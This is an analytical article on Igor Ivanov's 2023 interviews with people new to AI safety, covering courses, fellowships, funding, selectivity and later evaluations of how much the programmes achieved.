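# Igor Ivanov's 2023 Interviews on the Problems of Newcomers to AI Safety

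## Ways into AI safety work in 2023

Igor Ivanov, a clinical psychologist, interviewed 14 people new to AI safety, the research, policy and support work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. On 3 March 2023 he described their difficulties in *Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas to mitigate them*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Ivanov was entering the field himself at the time. *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists*, a later dialogue by Meindertsma and Ivanov, describes him as a psychotherapist for people who work on AI safety and an independent researcher in AI governance.

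Ivanov wrote that the programmes his interviewees valued could take only a fraction of the people who applied. The organisers' figures for 2022 and 2023 support this claim much more strongly at some stages of entry than at others.

### The work and the people doing it

The field was small. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimated in early 2023 that the equivalent of about 400 people worked on AI safety full-time. They worked at AI companies such as OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, at small non-profits and in a few university groups.

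Richard Ngo (2023), in *AGI safety career advice*, divided the work into alignment research and governance. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.) Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Ngo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, thought three kinds of alignment research were most promising. Scalable oversight uses powerful models to help produce better training signals for AI systems. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks work internally, and alignment theory is the search for formal frameworks for reasoning about advanced AI. In governance, he listed research into rules and how to enforce them (such as ways to track AI chips), efforts to get safety measures adopted inside AI companies, and jobs in government.

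He considered alignment "mentorship-constrained", so he advised beginners with little research experience to look first for the best mentor they could find. That might well be a professor outside the field, since most good research mentors did not yet work on alignment. He told people not to spend long on theory before starting. He said first-year undergraduate mathematics was enough to begin, coding mattered more, and replicating published papers was good practice. He advised would-be governance researchers to pick one narrow topic and write about it. He thought it plausible that a person with no background could advance the field's knowledge of such a topic within six months.

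Most programmes were designed for newcomers to start more gently, with an introductory course on the basics of AI safety. People took these courses alone or in a discussion group, and the courses did not themselves lead to a job. Introductory courses, career advice and fellowships are all part of field-building, which means bringing people into AI safety and helping them become useful there.

### Learning the basics

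The best-known course was AGI Safety Fundamentals, which its organisers renamed AI Safety Fundamentals in mid-2023. It grew out of a virtual seminar that effective altruists in Cambridge ran in the summer of 2021 for 168 participants. By early 2023 the same team had set up a non-profit, BlueDot Impact, to run it. Ngo wrote the curriculum for the alignment version, and a separate course covered governance.

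Participants in the alignment round of February to April 2023 spent eight weeks on reading and online small-group discussion, then four weeks on a project of their own. They were unpaid. *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals* put the workload at about four hours a week, so that people could keep their jobs or studies. The organisers most wanted software engineers and students of technical subjects who might go on to alignment research, but they expected a quarter to a half of the places to go to people from other backgrounds. They grouped participants by experience and gave each group a facilitator who knew the field.

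The alignment course was not especially hard to get into, at least in 2022. According to BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI Alignment Course Impact*, 450 people applied that year and 342 received offers, about three in four. The February 2023 round may have been more selective, since the organisers remarked on the high level of interest. Rejected applicants missed out on the facilitator and the company of other participants, but they could still read the curriculum online or look for a local group that used it to run its own courses. According to BlueDot Impact, there were over 100 such groups worldwide by about the end of 2023.

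The course's weak point was its closing project, which was supposed to help people work out a next step or pick up relevant skills. BlueDot Impact later judged the project weeks of February 2023 "totally unstructured and not helpful", and the organisers rebuilt them over the rest of that year. Their systems were also very simple at the time. A new course started only every four or five months, and nobody reliably recorded who attended the sessions.

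### Getting advice

80,000 Hours offered free one-to-one calls with a career adviser. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our advisors want to talk with more people than ever before* (2022), an adviser could discuss which problem to work on, compare career options, introduce the caller to experts and hiring managers, and suggest jobs or sources of funding. Both undergraduates and experienced professionals could apply. For newcomers without contacts, the introductions were probably the hardest to get elsewhere.

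Demand for these calls grew much faster than the supply. The yearly totals below come from 80,000 Hours; the last column is simple division.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |

The last column counts calls, and one person may have had more than one, so it is not an acceptance rate. For 2021, 80,000 Hours reported speaking to about half of those who applied, well above 38 in 100, so the two figures must have been counted differently. The service covered every cause the organisation recommended, and the totals do not show how many applicants wanted to work on AI. Even so, applications more than tripled between 2021 and 2023, while calls less than doubled.

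Ivanov's description fits here. 80,000 Hours turned away some applicants, such as first-year students, because they stood to gain more from its free career guide than from a short conversation, so rejection did not always mean that an adviser thought poorly of the applicant. It also tried to refer those it turned away to other people or useful reading.

### Doing research under a mentor

After a course and perhaps a call, the usual next step was a research fellowship, in which a junior person does a project under a mentor. These fellowships are selective, usually paid, and last weeks or months. Ivanov named SERI MATS, AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and GovAI as the programmes offering mentorship, and wrote that competition for them was fierce.

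SERI MATS, the ML Alignment Theory Scholars programme of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, began with a single mentor, Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wanted to mentor more people than he could manage alone, so the Stanford group took over interviews and logistics. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline* records that they recruited 14 people from the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Hubinger gave each of them half an hour a week while they worked through shared readings and wrote up an existing piece of research. He then halved the group and gave the rest an hour a week while they attempted an open problem.

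The programme grew quickly. Its first full-scale cohort, in the summer of 2022, had 31 fellows and seven mentors, according to MATS's *Jay Bailey*, a profile of a former participant. The next cohort, that winter, had 57 scholars. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* listed difficulty finding mentors, a lack of peers to discuss research with, financial instability and a low tolerance for risk among the obstacles that kept people out. Ivanov's interviewees described similar obstacles in his post the following year.

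For the summer of 2023, *SERI MATS* (2023) set out three phases:

- Four weeks of online training in June, part-time at first and then full-time. The programme had historically paid a stipend of $6,000 for this.
- Two months of full-time research in Berkeley, California, with housing, travel and a shared office. Each scholar had one to two hours a week with a mentor, and the stipend had historically been $16,000.
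- An optional extension of about four months, likely in London, subject to review by the mentor and by funders.

The ideal applicant already knew as much as the AGI Safety Fundamentals course taught and had done technical research, generally at postgraduate level. The organisers encouraged others to apply too, noting that several past scholars had not expected to get in. Selection depended mainly on research experience and on written answers to each mentor's questions, some of which were hard. *SERI MATS Program Winter 2022 Cohort* (2022) contained a similar warning.

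By the deadline in May, 460 people had applied. If the organisers had admitted 57 scholars, as in the previous cohort, about one applicant in eight would have had a place, far fewer than three in four. That ratio is only a guide, because the two figures come from different rounds. The applicants also outnumbered the field's estimated full-time workforce.

By default, scholars went on from training to the Berkeley phase, but their mentors made the final decision. In the discussion below *SERI MATS*, one person had heard of many earlier participants who learned only near the end of training that they could not continue, too late to make other plans for the summer. According to a reply, only two mentors, Neel Nanda and John Wentworth, were actively planning to reduce their number of scholars. Foreign scholars could also have trouble getting visas. The programme could support applications for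 short-stay business visas but could not sponsor the exchange-visitor visa that at least one consulate asked for, and in some countries the wait for an appointment was long.

Each place took up an experienced researcher's time, so money alone could not have produced many more. The summer 2023 announcement listed 15 mentors. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 20 mentors supervised 63 scholars the following winter, only six more scholars than a year earlier.

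AI Safety Camp tried to get round this shortage by finding people who had a promising project but were not yet established, making them research leads and letting others join their teams. Its organisers said they did not want to compete for the time of well-known mentors. In 2023 the camp ran online and part-time over several months, which suited people on the edge of the community who could not move or leave a job, but a place on it did not replace a salary.

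PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) ran a paid three-month summer fellowship that paired researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience and philosophy with mentors in AI safety. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, offered paid three-month fellowships in summer and winter to people who wanted to work on governance. A few schemes were broader. The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, for example, ran a paid ten-week fellowship in the summer of 2022 that had a track for AI projects and was open to undergraduates.

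### Getting paid

A fellowship stipend covered a few months. After that a newcomer needed a salaried post, a funded place at a university or a grant.

There were few salaried jobs in AI safety. *SERI MATS* listed 17 organisations, many of them very small, and four academic groups where its scholars might look for work. The 80,000 Hours job board had 4,317 vacancies in 2022 and 5,210 in 2023, but these covered every cause the organisation cared about. Competition there was also rising, with the average vacancy drawing about 100 clicks in 2022 and 150 in 2023, according to 80,000 Hours. Some people got round the shortage by proposing new roles to organisations. Ngo had a friend who had held four posts at four leading alignment organisations, none of which had planned the role before she approached them. He offered this as encouragement, but an outsider with no contacts would have found it hard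 to copy.

The remaining route was an individual grant. A person proposed some months of research or study, with a budget that included living costs, and a funder paid them directly. They had no employer and usually no promise of anything afterwards. *SERI MATS* named two funders for scholars who wanted to continue independently: Open Philanthropy, a large foundation, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and regrants them. The programme's own extension phase also depended partly on these funders, and *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24* (2023) told applicants that admission to it rested largely on their mentor's endorsement and on securing outside money.

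Funding for this work had become harder to find. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a new foundation that had made grants quickly that year, many to individuals and small projects in AI safety. The fund's staff resigned within days and warned that the fund probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. A prize competition that FTX had launched for new arguments about the risks of AI also ended, and Open Philanthropy started one of its own in early 2023.

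The larger field-building organisations survived. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported significant disruption, lost its chief executive to work on crisis management at its parent charity, and expected the climate to heavily affect its fundraising. But it planned to expand its staff by about half in 2023, and its yearly costs rose from $6.66 million to $9.09 million. MATS also kept growing. It cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for the winter of 2023–24, but the organisers attributed this to feedback from former scholars.

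Individuals had fewer funding options. After the Future Fund closed, people seeking a first grant depended heavily on the Long-Term Future Fund, where a few mostly part-time managers judged applications. In late summer 2023, those managers publicly asked for donations because the fund was unusually short of money.

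## What fourteen newcomers told Ivanov

Ivanov wanted ideas for projects that would help newcomers. He looked for in-depth studies of their difficulties, found none, and interviewed 14 people himself. Most had become interested in AI safety 6 to 18 months earlier.

In his semi-structured interviews, Ivanov followed a script but let the conversation depart from it. This suits an interviewer who does not yet know which problems matter, because people can raise ones he had not thought to ask about. But the interviews differed, so someone who never mentioned a difficulty may still have had it. Ivanov thought the sample was too small for statistics and worried that percentages would mislead. For most findings he wrote "some" or "almost half" and gave no count.

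Ivanov found most of the interviewees through the AI Alignment Slack, an online chat group. When he invited people, he told them he wanted to ask about their problems.

### What they found difficult

| Difficulty | How many reported it, in Ivanov's terms |
|---|---|
| The field is hard to navigate | Almost all |
| No financially stable job in AI safety | 12 of 14 |
| Nobody nearby who shares the interest | Almost half, including almost all of those outside the US and UK |
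| Anxiety or depressive symptoms | Nearly half, from mild to debilitating |
| Important information is scattered | Some; most had no trouble keeping up |

Newcomers who found AI safety hard to navigate said it had many research topics and many people to follow, with little of it arranged for beginners. People from backgrounds unusual in the field, such as psychology or product management at start-ups, had the most trouble. Newcomers also complained that important writing was scattered across personal blogs, Twitter, news sites and LessWrong, a discussion site where much alignment research first comes out. Other people were already trying to gather some of this material. LessWrong's *AI Alignment Fieldbuilding*, a list of posts on the subject, includes a directory of AI safety communities from October 2022 and a map of the field from April 2023, a month after Ivanov wrote.

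Interviewees often mentioned two services as valuable. Career advice from 80,000 Hours had helped them understand their preferences and abilities, meet the right people and choose a next step. The AGI Safety Fundamentals course had helped them get oriented in the field. Several interviewees also said that people in AI safety were generally willing to help newcomers.

This help covered only the basics. Ivanov wrote that the field had far more junior people than it could absorb, and too few experienced people to guide them. One interviewee wanted to work on interpretability but did not know how to do useful research in it. Only interpretability researchers at a handful of organisations, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, were qualified to explain how. Newcomers in this position could not easily tell what would get them a job or what would be a real contribution.

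Many of the 14 had applied for numerous fellowships and posts. Two said they did not know how to earn money by contributing to AI safety, and that they carried on only because they already had enough to live on. Ivanov's finding about money concerns paid work, and he did not analyse who applied for grants, who received them or how funders decided. Most newcomers probably had jobs in mind anyway. Ash Jafari's *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* (2022) looked at the plans of 61 people who answered a survey about AGI Safety Fundamentals. The vast majority intended to look for a job, internship or fellowship after the course, and only two said they would seek funding.

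Having 12 of 14 newcomers without a stable job in AI safety may be less bad than it sounds, since some could have had stable jobs elsewhere or been students. Changing careers also takes time, and most of these people had been interested in the subject for a year and a half at most. Ivanov did not compare them with newcomers to other small research fields, where stable jobs may be just as rare at that stage.

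### Isolation and fear

A number of interviewees thought a career in AI safety would probably require moving to the US or the UK, which they saw as a further barrier. The link between isolation and geography is the clearest difference between groups that Ivanov reported, but it is based on very few people. If almost half of the 14 had no like-minded company, and these included almost everyone living outside the two countries, then at most about seven interviewees lived outside them.

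Some interviewees expected AGI within several years and others within several decades. Some thought humanity was basically doomed, while others put the chance of doom below 10%. Ivanov's impression was that this range of views resembled that of the field as a whole.

The effect on their lives varied as much. Some reported no anxiety about AI. One made only short-term investments, and several were unsure whether to have children. Ivanov thought the problem deserved more attention than it got, but he had not designed the interviews to study it and did not explore it in depth. He did not report using a standard questionnaire, so we cannot compare the share with symptoms to rates in the general population. He also could not separate the effects of fear of AI from those of repeated rejection, uncertain income or loneliness, which some of the same people may well have experienced. He later returned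 to the subject in *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*.

### How much 14 interviews can show

If Ivanov had drawn his 14 people at random from all newcomers, the two with stable jobs (14%) would give an exact 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 43%. If only 2% of newcomers had stable jobs, a random 14 would include two or more of them about one time in 40. If 43% did, a random 14 would include two or fewer about as rarely. Even a random sample of this size could not have shown whether stable jobs were almost unheard of or fairly common among newcomers.

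His sample was not random, and the interval doesn't account for that. The main worry is self-selection, meaning that people who chose to take part may differ from those who did not. Ivanov himself noted that people without problems may have been less inclined to answer an invitation to talk about problems. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of newcomers had stable jobs, and that those without one were twice as likely to volunteer. The expected share of volunteers with stable jobs would then be 0.3 / (0.3 + 2 × 0.7), or about 18%. That is two or three people in 14, close to the 14% Ivanov found, even though the true share in this example is 30%. More interviews recruited in the same way would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this bias.

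Other distortions may have worked in the opposite direction. Finding the Slack group took some knowledge of the field, so Ivanov suspected he had missed very recent arrivals and people with a more casual interest. Few of those people are likely to have had jobs in AI safety. He also spoke to nobody who had given up. One interviewee knew a couple of talented people who had lost interest because of problems like these and gone to work on other topics. People who leave probably had the worst difficulties, and a survey of an active community will rarely reach them. It is hard to say in which direction the results are biased overall.

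The interviews are still useful, because finding a problem takes much less evidence than measuring how common it is. If a difficulty affects one newcomer in five, the chance that at least one of 14 randomly chosen newcomers has it is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or about 96%. For a difficulty that affects one in twenty, the chance is about 51%. Fourteen open conversations are therefore likely to reveal most of the common problems, if people mention them, and will miss many of the rare ones. Self-selection also matters less for finding problems. If several people say they have nobody to talk to about AI safety, then that problem exists, however common it is.

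Interviews can also show how one problem leads to another, which a list of percentages would not. In Ivanov's account, the lack of a clear map makes newcomers depend on personal guidance. Few people can give that guidance, so newcomers do not know which skills or projects would get them hired, and many keep applying without success. Those outside the US and UK have fewer people to ask. This sequence is plausible, and interviewees described each step, but it would take larger studies to establish whether it holds for newcomers in general.

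### Earlier interviews

Ivanov was largely right that nobody had studied these difficulties in depth, but Chris Leong had already heard about them in conversations with about sixteen people, and had published his notes as *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*. Leong spoke to Evan Hubinger while Hubinger's mentorship scheme was running. That scheme was announced in December 2021, according to LessWrong, more than a year before Ivanov's post. Leong warned that his interviewees were not a random sample, because some were people he had wanted to talk to anyway and he had been reluctant to take up the time of very senior researchers.

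Many of them ran programmes or did research, but several were struggling to get in or had left. Their complaints were much like those that Ivanov heard:

- A former alignment researcher named Richard called money the biggest barrier and said that beginners had trouble knowing what to study, or how.
- Logan, who had funding to do research, found that each post he read linked to many more, and that he could not easily judge which were worth reading.
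- One anonymous interviewee had found the attempt to enter the field demoralising, partly because organisations gave so little feedback.
- Another was trying to move into alignment from a demanding post-doctoral job in pure mathematics, and felt that an 80,000 Hours adviser had not quite understood how hard that was. This person suggested a mental health referral system for people trying to break in.

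Leong's notes explain more fully than Ivanov's post why capable people got stuck. JJ Hepburn, who ran a support organisation for people entering the field, thought assessors worried more about accepting a weak candidate than about missing a good one. Some able people had no proof of their ability to put on an application. A person who narrowly missed one prestigious programme then looked weaker to the next, so a small early difference could grow. Hepburn also knew people who would not apply again after the Long-Term Future Fund turned them down without feedback.

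Adam Shimi, who coordinated mentors for AI Safety Camp, described the obstacles in continental Europe. Funding was hard to get without personal recommendations, and people needed a visa to stay in the San Francisco Bay Area or Britain, where most of the field worked. He thought a first grant was fairly easy to get, but there was no plan for long-term support outside the big laboratories. A year away could also damage a person's previous career if the move failed. These details help explain why Ivanov's interviewees outside the US and UK saw relocation as a barrier.

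Leong did not combine his notes into findings. He wrote that they were very hard to summarise because everyone had different ideas about what the field needed. Many of the people he spoke to wanted the field to grow, but he warned that such proposals were bound to be popular when so many people were trying to get in, so their popularity was poor evidence that they were right. This warning applies equally to Ivanov's interviews.

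*How to become an AI safety researcher*, another earlier set of interviews, covered the skills and career paths of eleven people, most of them established or well on their way. All had studied a scientific or technical subject, almost all had done at least part of a PhD, and many had taken part in a programme for early-career researchers. Three named Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book on the risks of AI far more capable than people, as a particular influence. Several of Ivanov's interviewees had also come to AI safety through it. The interviewer warned of survivorship bias, since a study of only those who succeeded cannot show how many others took the same steps and failed.

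Ivanov's interviews partly fill a gap left by the two earlier sets. He spoke mainly to people who were still trying to enter the field, and he looked for what their accounts had in common. But if he had found Leong's notes, he could have started from a list of known problems and asked about each in every interview.

### What Ivanov proposed

To help beginners, Ivanov suggested supporting the existing projects that did the most good and making them easier to scale. He also wanted people like his interviewees, who knew the basics but were not top researchers, to advise those who knew nothing about the field. In his experience, many people at that level might be willing to do this.

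This second idea is attractive because it takes up little of senior researchers' time. Hepburn was already doing something similar when Leong spoke to him. He met about two new people a week, most of them early in their careers, and introduced them to colleagues and possible mentors. They were often too afraid of rejection to approach these people themselves. But an adviser who is only a year ahead can explain which course to take and may still be unable to judge a research plan. Hubinger told Leong that the easiest way to gain a working understanding of AI safety was to copy it from someone who had one. He thought reading was not enough because learners needed to be able to question and test that understanding. The interviewee who wanted to work on interpretability needed this kind of help.

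Ivanov thought the most important problem was too little mentorship for people past the basics. He argued that a fixed curriculum and a discussion group could serve absolute beginners, but that the field was too varied and changed too fast for this to work later on. Ngo also sees alignment as constrained by mentorship, and the competition for places on research fellowships is consistent with that view.

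By contrast, one of Leong's anonymous interviewees thought that far too few people worked on alignment and that funders should support anyone who could understand the ideas and was willing to try. Ten billion dollars would pay for more than 166,000 years of work at $60,000 a year, while the whole field was then doing perhaps 200 years of work annually. The arithmetic is correct but covers only salaries. Another of Leong's interviewees said that few people could both do alignment research and manage others, and that these skills took time to develop. If nobody is free to supervise applicants, a field can be unable to use most of them even when it has far too few researchers.

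Logan, who credited Shimi with the idea, suggested that established researchers make scarce expertise go further by writing research proposals for juniors to carry out. AI Safety Camp was planning a similar change when Leong did his interviews. Mentors had often had little interest in participants' project ideas and were hard to bring back for another round, so the next camp would let mentors propose the problems.

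Ivanov's remaining proposal was to support people's mental health, both because he would rather people did not suffer and because he thought healthy researchers get more done. As a first step, he invited readers to write to him if fears about AI were affecting their mental health or life choices, and offered to help where he could.

He also thought there was little time to prepare. He expected the public to start taking the risks of AI more seriously, and the field to receive "a big surge of money and talent" soon afterwards. He thought money would make some problems much easier to solve, but that others needed action before the surge came. The forecast was bold, coming less than four months after the collapse of FTX. He gave no date or amount, so its accuracy is hard to judge precisely. The forecast also makes his main proposal more important, since a surge of new people would lengthen the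 wait for mentors unless the number of mentors grew as well.

The post attracted little public discussion. Ivanov posted it on LessWrong on 1 March 2023, and it received 38 points from readers' votes and four comments. On the EA Forum, where he posted it two days later, it received 20 points and no comments. A list of field-building ideas that Severin Seehrich had posted on LessWrong in January received 68 points and 28 comments.

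## What the programmes' own records show

Ivanov's first priority was more mentorship for people who had got past the basics, and programmes have since added many mentored places. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek (2026) expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, at least five times the number who worked on AI safety full-time in early 2023. Żurek had been in the field for only four months, and her rough estimate may count people twice if they did two fellowships in a year. Even so, individual programmes have clearly grown too.

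### More places, longer odds

By the summer of 2026, MATS was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors, up from 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* The number of fellows per mentor therefore fell from about three to just over one. MATS also added a ten-week autumn fellowship in 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. It offered these fellows $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing.

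AI companies now run fellowships as well. OpenAI started one that runs from September 2026 to February 2027. Anthropic's lasts four months and pays $3,850 a week, according to *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of the company's announcement.

Getting into these programmes is still hard. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London for about 25 people at a time, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and puts the rate at similar programmes between 1% and 5%. Żurek found that many accept less than 3%. MATS was slightly less selective in the summer of 2026, when 2,203 people applied and 126 received offers, or 5.7%. Three years earlier, roughly one applicant in eight had got in. Over those three years, applications grew almost fivefold, while places little more than doubled.

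Acceptance rates also fall when each person applies to more programmes. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people each apply to eight programmes, which have 2,400 places in total. The programmes receive 80,000 applications and accept 3% of them, but if every place goes to a different person, 24% of the applicants get in somewhere. Nobody has published how many different people actually apply, so the chance that a newcomer who applies widely will get in somewhere is unknown, though it is probably well above 3%.

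Applying to many programmes takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on MATS alone: four on the general form, 13 on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. MATS then rejected the application. Much of the general form could be reused elsewhere, but the mentor applications took most of the time.

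Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, according to Żurek. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, said that if 15 of 100 applicants meet its fixed standard, the course runs with 15 people, even if it has room for 25. Adding places does little for newcomers whom selectors judge to be below the standard.

Those judgements are quite unreliable. MATS (2026) compared admitted applicants' applications with their mentors' later ratings. The applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Coding test scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the mentors' ratings. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because only admitted applicants have ratings, and they differ less from one another than the whole pool does. Still, many admitted and rejected applicants must be about equally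 good.

### Where former fellows went

MATS has published more about its alumni than most programmes. In 2024 it surveyed people from its first four cohorts, which ended in the summer of 2023, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of these, 78% were working on alignment, 49% in a job or internship and 29% as independent researchers.

A 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, of whom 56 said they worked on alignment. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in its surveys, so the true figure was probably below 78%.

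According to newer MATS figures from Żurek, 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and 10% founded an organisation in the field. A further alumni survey, in the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 responses. MATS warned that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer, and treated the results as an upper bound on its impact. When it asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Unlike skills, which make a person more useful, a stronger CV or a reference may mostly move one applicant ahead of another.

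Chris Clay collected 647 profiles of current and former fellows from nine fellowships, about a third of them from MATS, and estimated that around 80% were still working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of such work, produced the figure quickly with AI tools and his own judgement, and called it directional. His profiles came from people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni, and someone who has left the field may well have removed the mention.

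Clay's count of repeat fellowships is more reliable. He found that 139 people, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Some programmes act as stepping stones to others. Of the alumni of ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, 20% did another one afterwards, compared with 7% of MATS alumni. Doing two three-month fellowships may be a sensible way to change careers, but it may also mean that people who cannot find a job are taking places that newcomers could have had. Clay's data cannot separate these explanations.

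### Who would have got there anyway

None of these percentages measures counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. People apply to an AI safety fellowship because they already want to work on AI safety, and selectors choose the applicants most likely to succeed, so many participants would have entered the field anyway.

For an outside assessment of AI Safety Camp, the consultancy Arb Research surveyed participants from all the camps and received 24 replies, from about one in ten. Seventeen of the 24 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it, but only four said the camp had been pivotal in getting them started.

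Because replies to such surveys tend to come from people with strong opinions, Arb also traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. Of these, 21 had published on AI or AI safety since the camp, not counting their camp projects, and had published nothing before. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or related fields left eight people, or 7.9%, whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. Arb estimated the share at 5% to 10%, with 70% confidence, and the cost at roughly $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

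Arb had no comparison group of similar people who did not attend, so even the lower figure depends on its judgement about eight careers. The camp had commissioned the work, and Holton and Yagudin, who wrote it up, disclosed that Arb's directors were former participants. One of them appears in the assessment as a typical researcher the camp had produced. Despite these ties, Arb published a much less flattering number than it could have.

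### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, reviewed how 17 talent programmes measured their own impact. The programmes included MATS, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS, ERA and Anthropic's fellowship. She used AI to search for published findings, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme had published or done | Programmes out of 17 |
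|---|---|
| A comparison group, or any follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed its counterfactual impact relied on participants' own opinions. Some provided even less evidence. BlueDot Impact, which had raised $35 million, advertised that 25% of graduates found "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such roles or giving the number of graduates. LASR Labs, a research programme, reported only in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni had gone on to work in AI safety or security. Talos, a fellowship in European AI policy, did give its numbers, 58 of 83 alumni, in an appeal for donations.

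Thomas-Walters thought the best-funded organisations shared the least, and cited AI Safety Camp as a poorly funded programme that had paid for an honest assessment. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, replied that the camp had commissioned it because its fundraising was failing, while richer programmes had little reason to. The timing supports him, since the camp's organisers were short of money when they announced Arb's early results, and warned that the camp would probably end. Thomas-Walters also wrote that the camp had never held a grant from a major funder, but the EA Forum topic guide's entry *AI Safety Camp* lists one from the FTX Future Fund in 2022 and several from the Long-Term Future Fund.

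She also misdated Clay's request for help in finding out how many fellows would have entered AI safety anyway. She put it in January 2024, when MATS had about 157 alumni and 63 current scholars. But Clay had 218 MATS profiles and thought he had found at most half of all alumni, and a reader of his post cited MATS's own total of 446. She probably meant January 2026, in which case the field had left his question unanswered for months rather than years.

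Kidd pointed out that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, had evaluated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. In Multiplier's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a member of the foundation's staff also cites its own survey work as evidence that such programmes have had large effects. Kidd thought the foundation's staff might judge AI safety programmes better than outside evaluators, because the work takes specialist knowledge. But applicants, smaller donors and rival programmes cannot check or learn from unpublished evaluations.

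### Comparing fellows with near misses

Thomas-Walters proposed a cheap way to get better estimates of a programme's effect. Programmes already have the scores of everyone who applied, including those they narrowly rejected. If scores are noisy, applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be much alike, except that one group got in. A later difference between their careers is then a reasonable estimate of the programme's effect. Researchers have used this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to study early-career research grants and a start-up accelerator.

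An evaluator would first fix the outcome. Thomas-Walters suggested full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a secondary measure. The evaluator would then look up both groups on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, so that nobody had to answer a survey, and estimate:

effect at the cutoff = share in the field just above it − share in the field just below it

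Suppose that 80% of fellows near the cutoff end up in the field, and so do 65% of near-miss applicants. The programme's estimated effect is then 15 percentage points. Assuming the programme discouraged nobody from entering the field, out of 100 such fellows about 65 would have entered it anyway, 15 entered because of the programme, and 20 did not enter. A programme could truthfully advertise the 80% figure even if it reached that figure mostly because it selected good applicants.

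Thomas-Walters acknowledged that most cohorts are too small for this on their own, and one reader warned that a small study could miss a real effect. If MATS had these results for its 126 offers and the 63 people on its waiting list in the summer of 2026, a simple comparison would give a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points. With 25 fellows and 25 near-miss applicants, the interval would be about −9 to 39 points, too wide to tell whether the programme helped. A full regression discontinuity analysis needs even more people. Thomas-Walters therefore wanted programmes to pool their data. She assumed that MATS had 60 scholars, about half its 2026 size, so it could contribute more than she thought.

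MATS's admissions process would also complicate the design. In 2026 MATS used a score cutoff to choose which applicants mentors would see, and mentors then ranked the ones they wanted. Applicants just above the cutoff almost never made a mentor's list, so comparing them with applicants just below it would show very little. The mentors' rankings offer a better dividing line, but that line differs from mentor to mentor.

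Many rejected applicants will try again or go elsewhere. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counted 569 people, about 26% of the summer 2026 pool, who had applied in an earlier round. If a near-miss applicant gets into Pivotal instead, comparing them with an applicant MATS admitted measures how much better MATS is than Pivotal. MATS could then show a small effect even if mentored fellowships in general made a large difference. To answer Ivanov's question of whether newcomers need mentorship, an evaluator would have to separate near-miss applicants who found a mentor elsewhere from those who never did, and the two groups probably differ in other ways.

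### What such a comparison could miss

Kidd's main reply was that MATS exists to get people into the field sooner. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, many of whom would get there eventually. In the 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. Thomas-Walters answered that the time to a first job is easy to observe and would suit her design well. An evaluator who only checked careers after 18 months could miss much of this speed-up.

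She also pointed to the 30% of MATS alumni in that survey who would have come without any stipend. She suspected that people this motivated would have entered the field anyway. That is plausible, but someone can want to do research and still have no one to supervise it. In an earlier comment, Kidd thought the fair comparison was with junior researchers who apply for a grant, move to a research hub and hope to find a mentor. He added that many of the people MATS rejected were already very proficient and had no better option.

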